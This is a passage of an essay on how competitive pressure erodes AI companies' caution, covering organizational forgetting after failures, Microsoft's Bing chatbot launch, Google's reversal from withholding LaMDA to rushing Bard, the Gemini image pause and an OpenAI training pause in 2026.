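Even a good routine may fade. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), a study of drug companies, the management researchers Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argue that a company learns after a serious error because the error turns its attention to safety. As time passes without another error, its attention drifts back to other goals, such as developing new products, and it gradually forgets what it learned. The next serious error starts the cycle again.

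Safety practices may weaken in the years after a failure, which would explain why NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger. A company may be most likely to cut its monitoring when it looks safest, after years without a failure. Drug companies differ from AI developers, though, because they have to report harmful side effects to regulators, so someone outside can notice when a company's standards slip.

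Microsoft still remembered Tay's failure when it launched Bing's chatbot in 2023. Scott was talking about Tay that same week. The company decided that the chance to overtake Google was worth the risk. If competition is the problem, reminding companies of past accidents will not be enough.

#### Google's reversal

Google is a better test of whether companies stay cautious under competition, because it had chatbots ready and held them back. In May 2021 it presented LaMDA, a system that could hold open-ended conversations, but did not release it to the general public. Two of the researchers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year, frustrated by the delay. They founded Character.AI, the company that Sewell Setzer's mother later sued, and released similar technology there despite Google's caution.

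OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In December, Google's leaders told employees that the company had to be more careful than a startup because people relied on its answers and it had more reputation to lose. Within weeks they were treating ChatGPT as an emergency. In January 2023, *The New York Times* reported on an internal Google plan to speed up safety reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

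Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February. Nadella said that week he hoped Microsoft would make Google "come out and show that they can dance". Mollman reports that Bard made a factual error in Google's promotional material and that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value. Google opened a public waiting list for Bard on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

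Google still took some precautions with Bard, giving it to a group of trusted testers first and then opening it gradually, starting in the United States and Britain. But the company had held back for well over a year and then changed its mind within weeks. The main change in that time was the competition, and there was no new evidence that chatbots had become safe.

Safety was probably not the only reason for the original delay. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce how many people see them. A company may also describe a commercial delay as caution. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence about safety than it first seems, though Google's leaders clearly also worried about false and offensive answers.

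The fall in Google's market value was also hard to interpret. Investors may have been punishing the company for Bard's mistake, for being late or for both, so a manager could conclude that the next product should be tested longer or released sooner.

Google could still be cautious when caution did less to hurt its competitive position. In February 2024, its Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazis. Google stopped it from generating images of people and took about six months to begin restoring the feature. The rest of Gemini stayed available, so Google could keep competing during the pause.

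OpenAI gave up more in August 2026, when it held back its largest training runs. Pachocki told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing "across labs and across countries". OpenAI's competitors had not committed to pausing with it.
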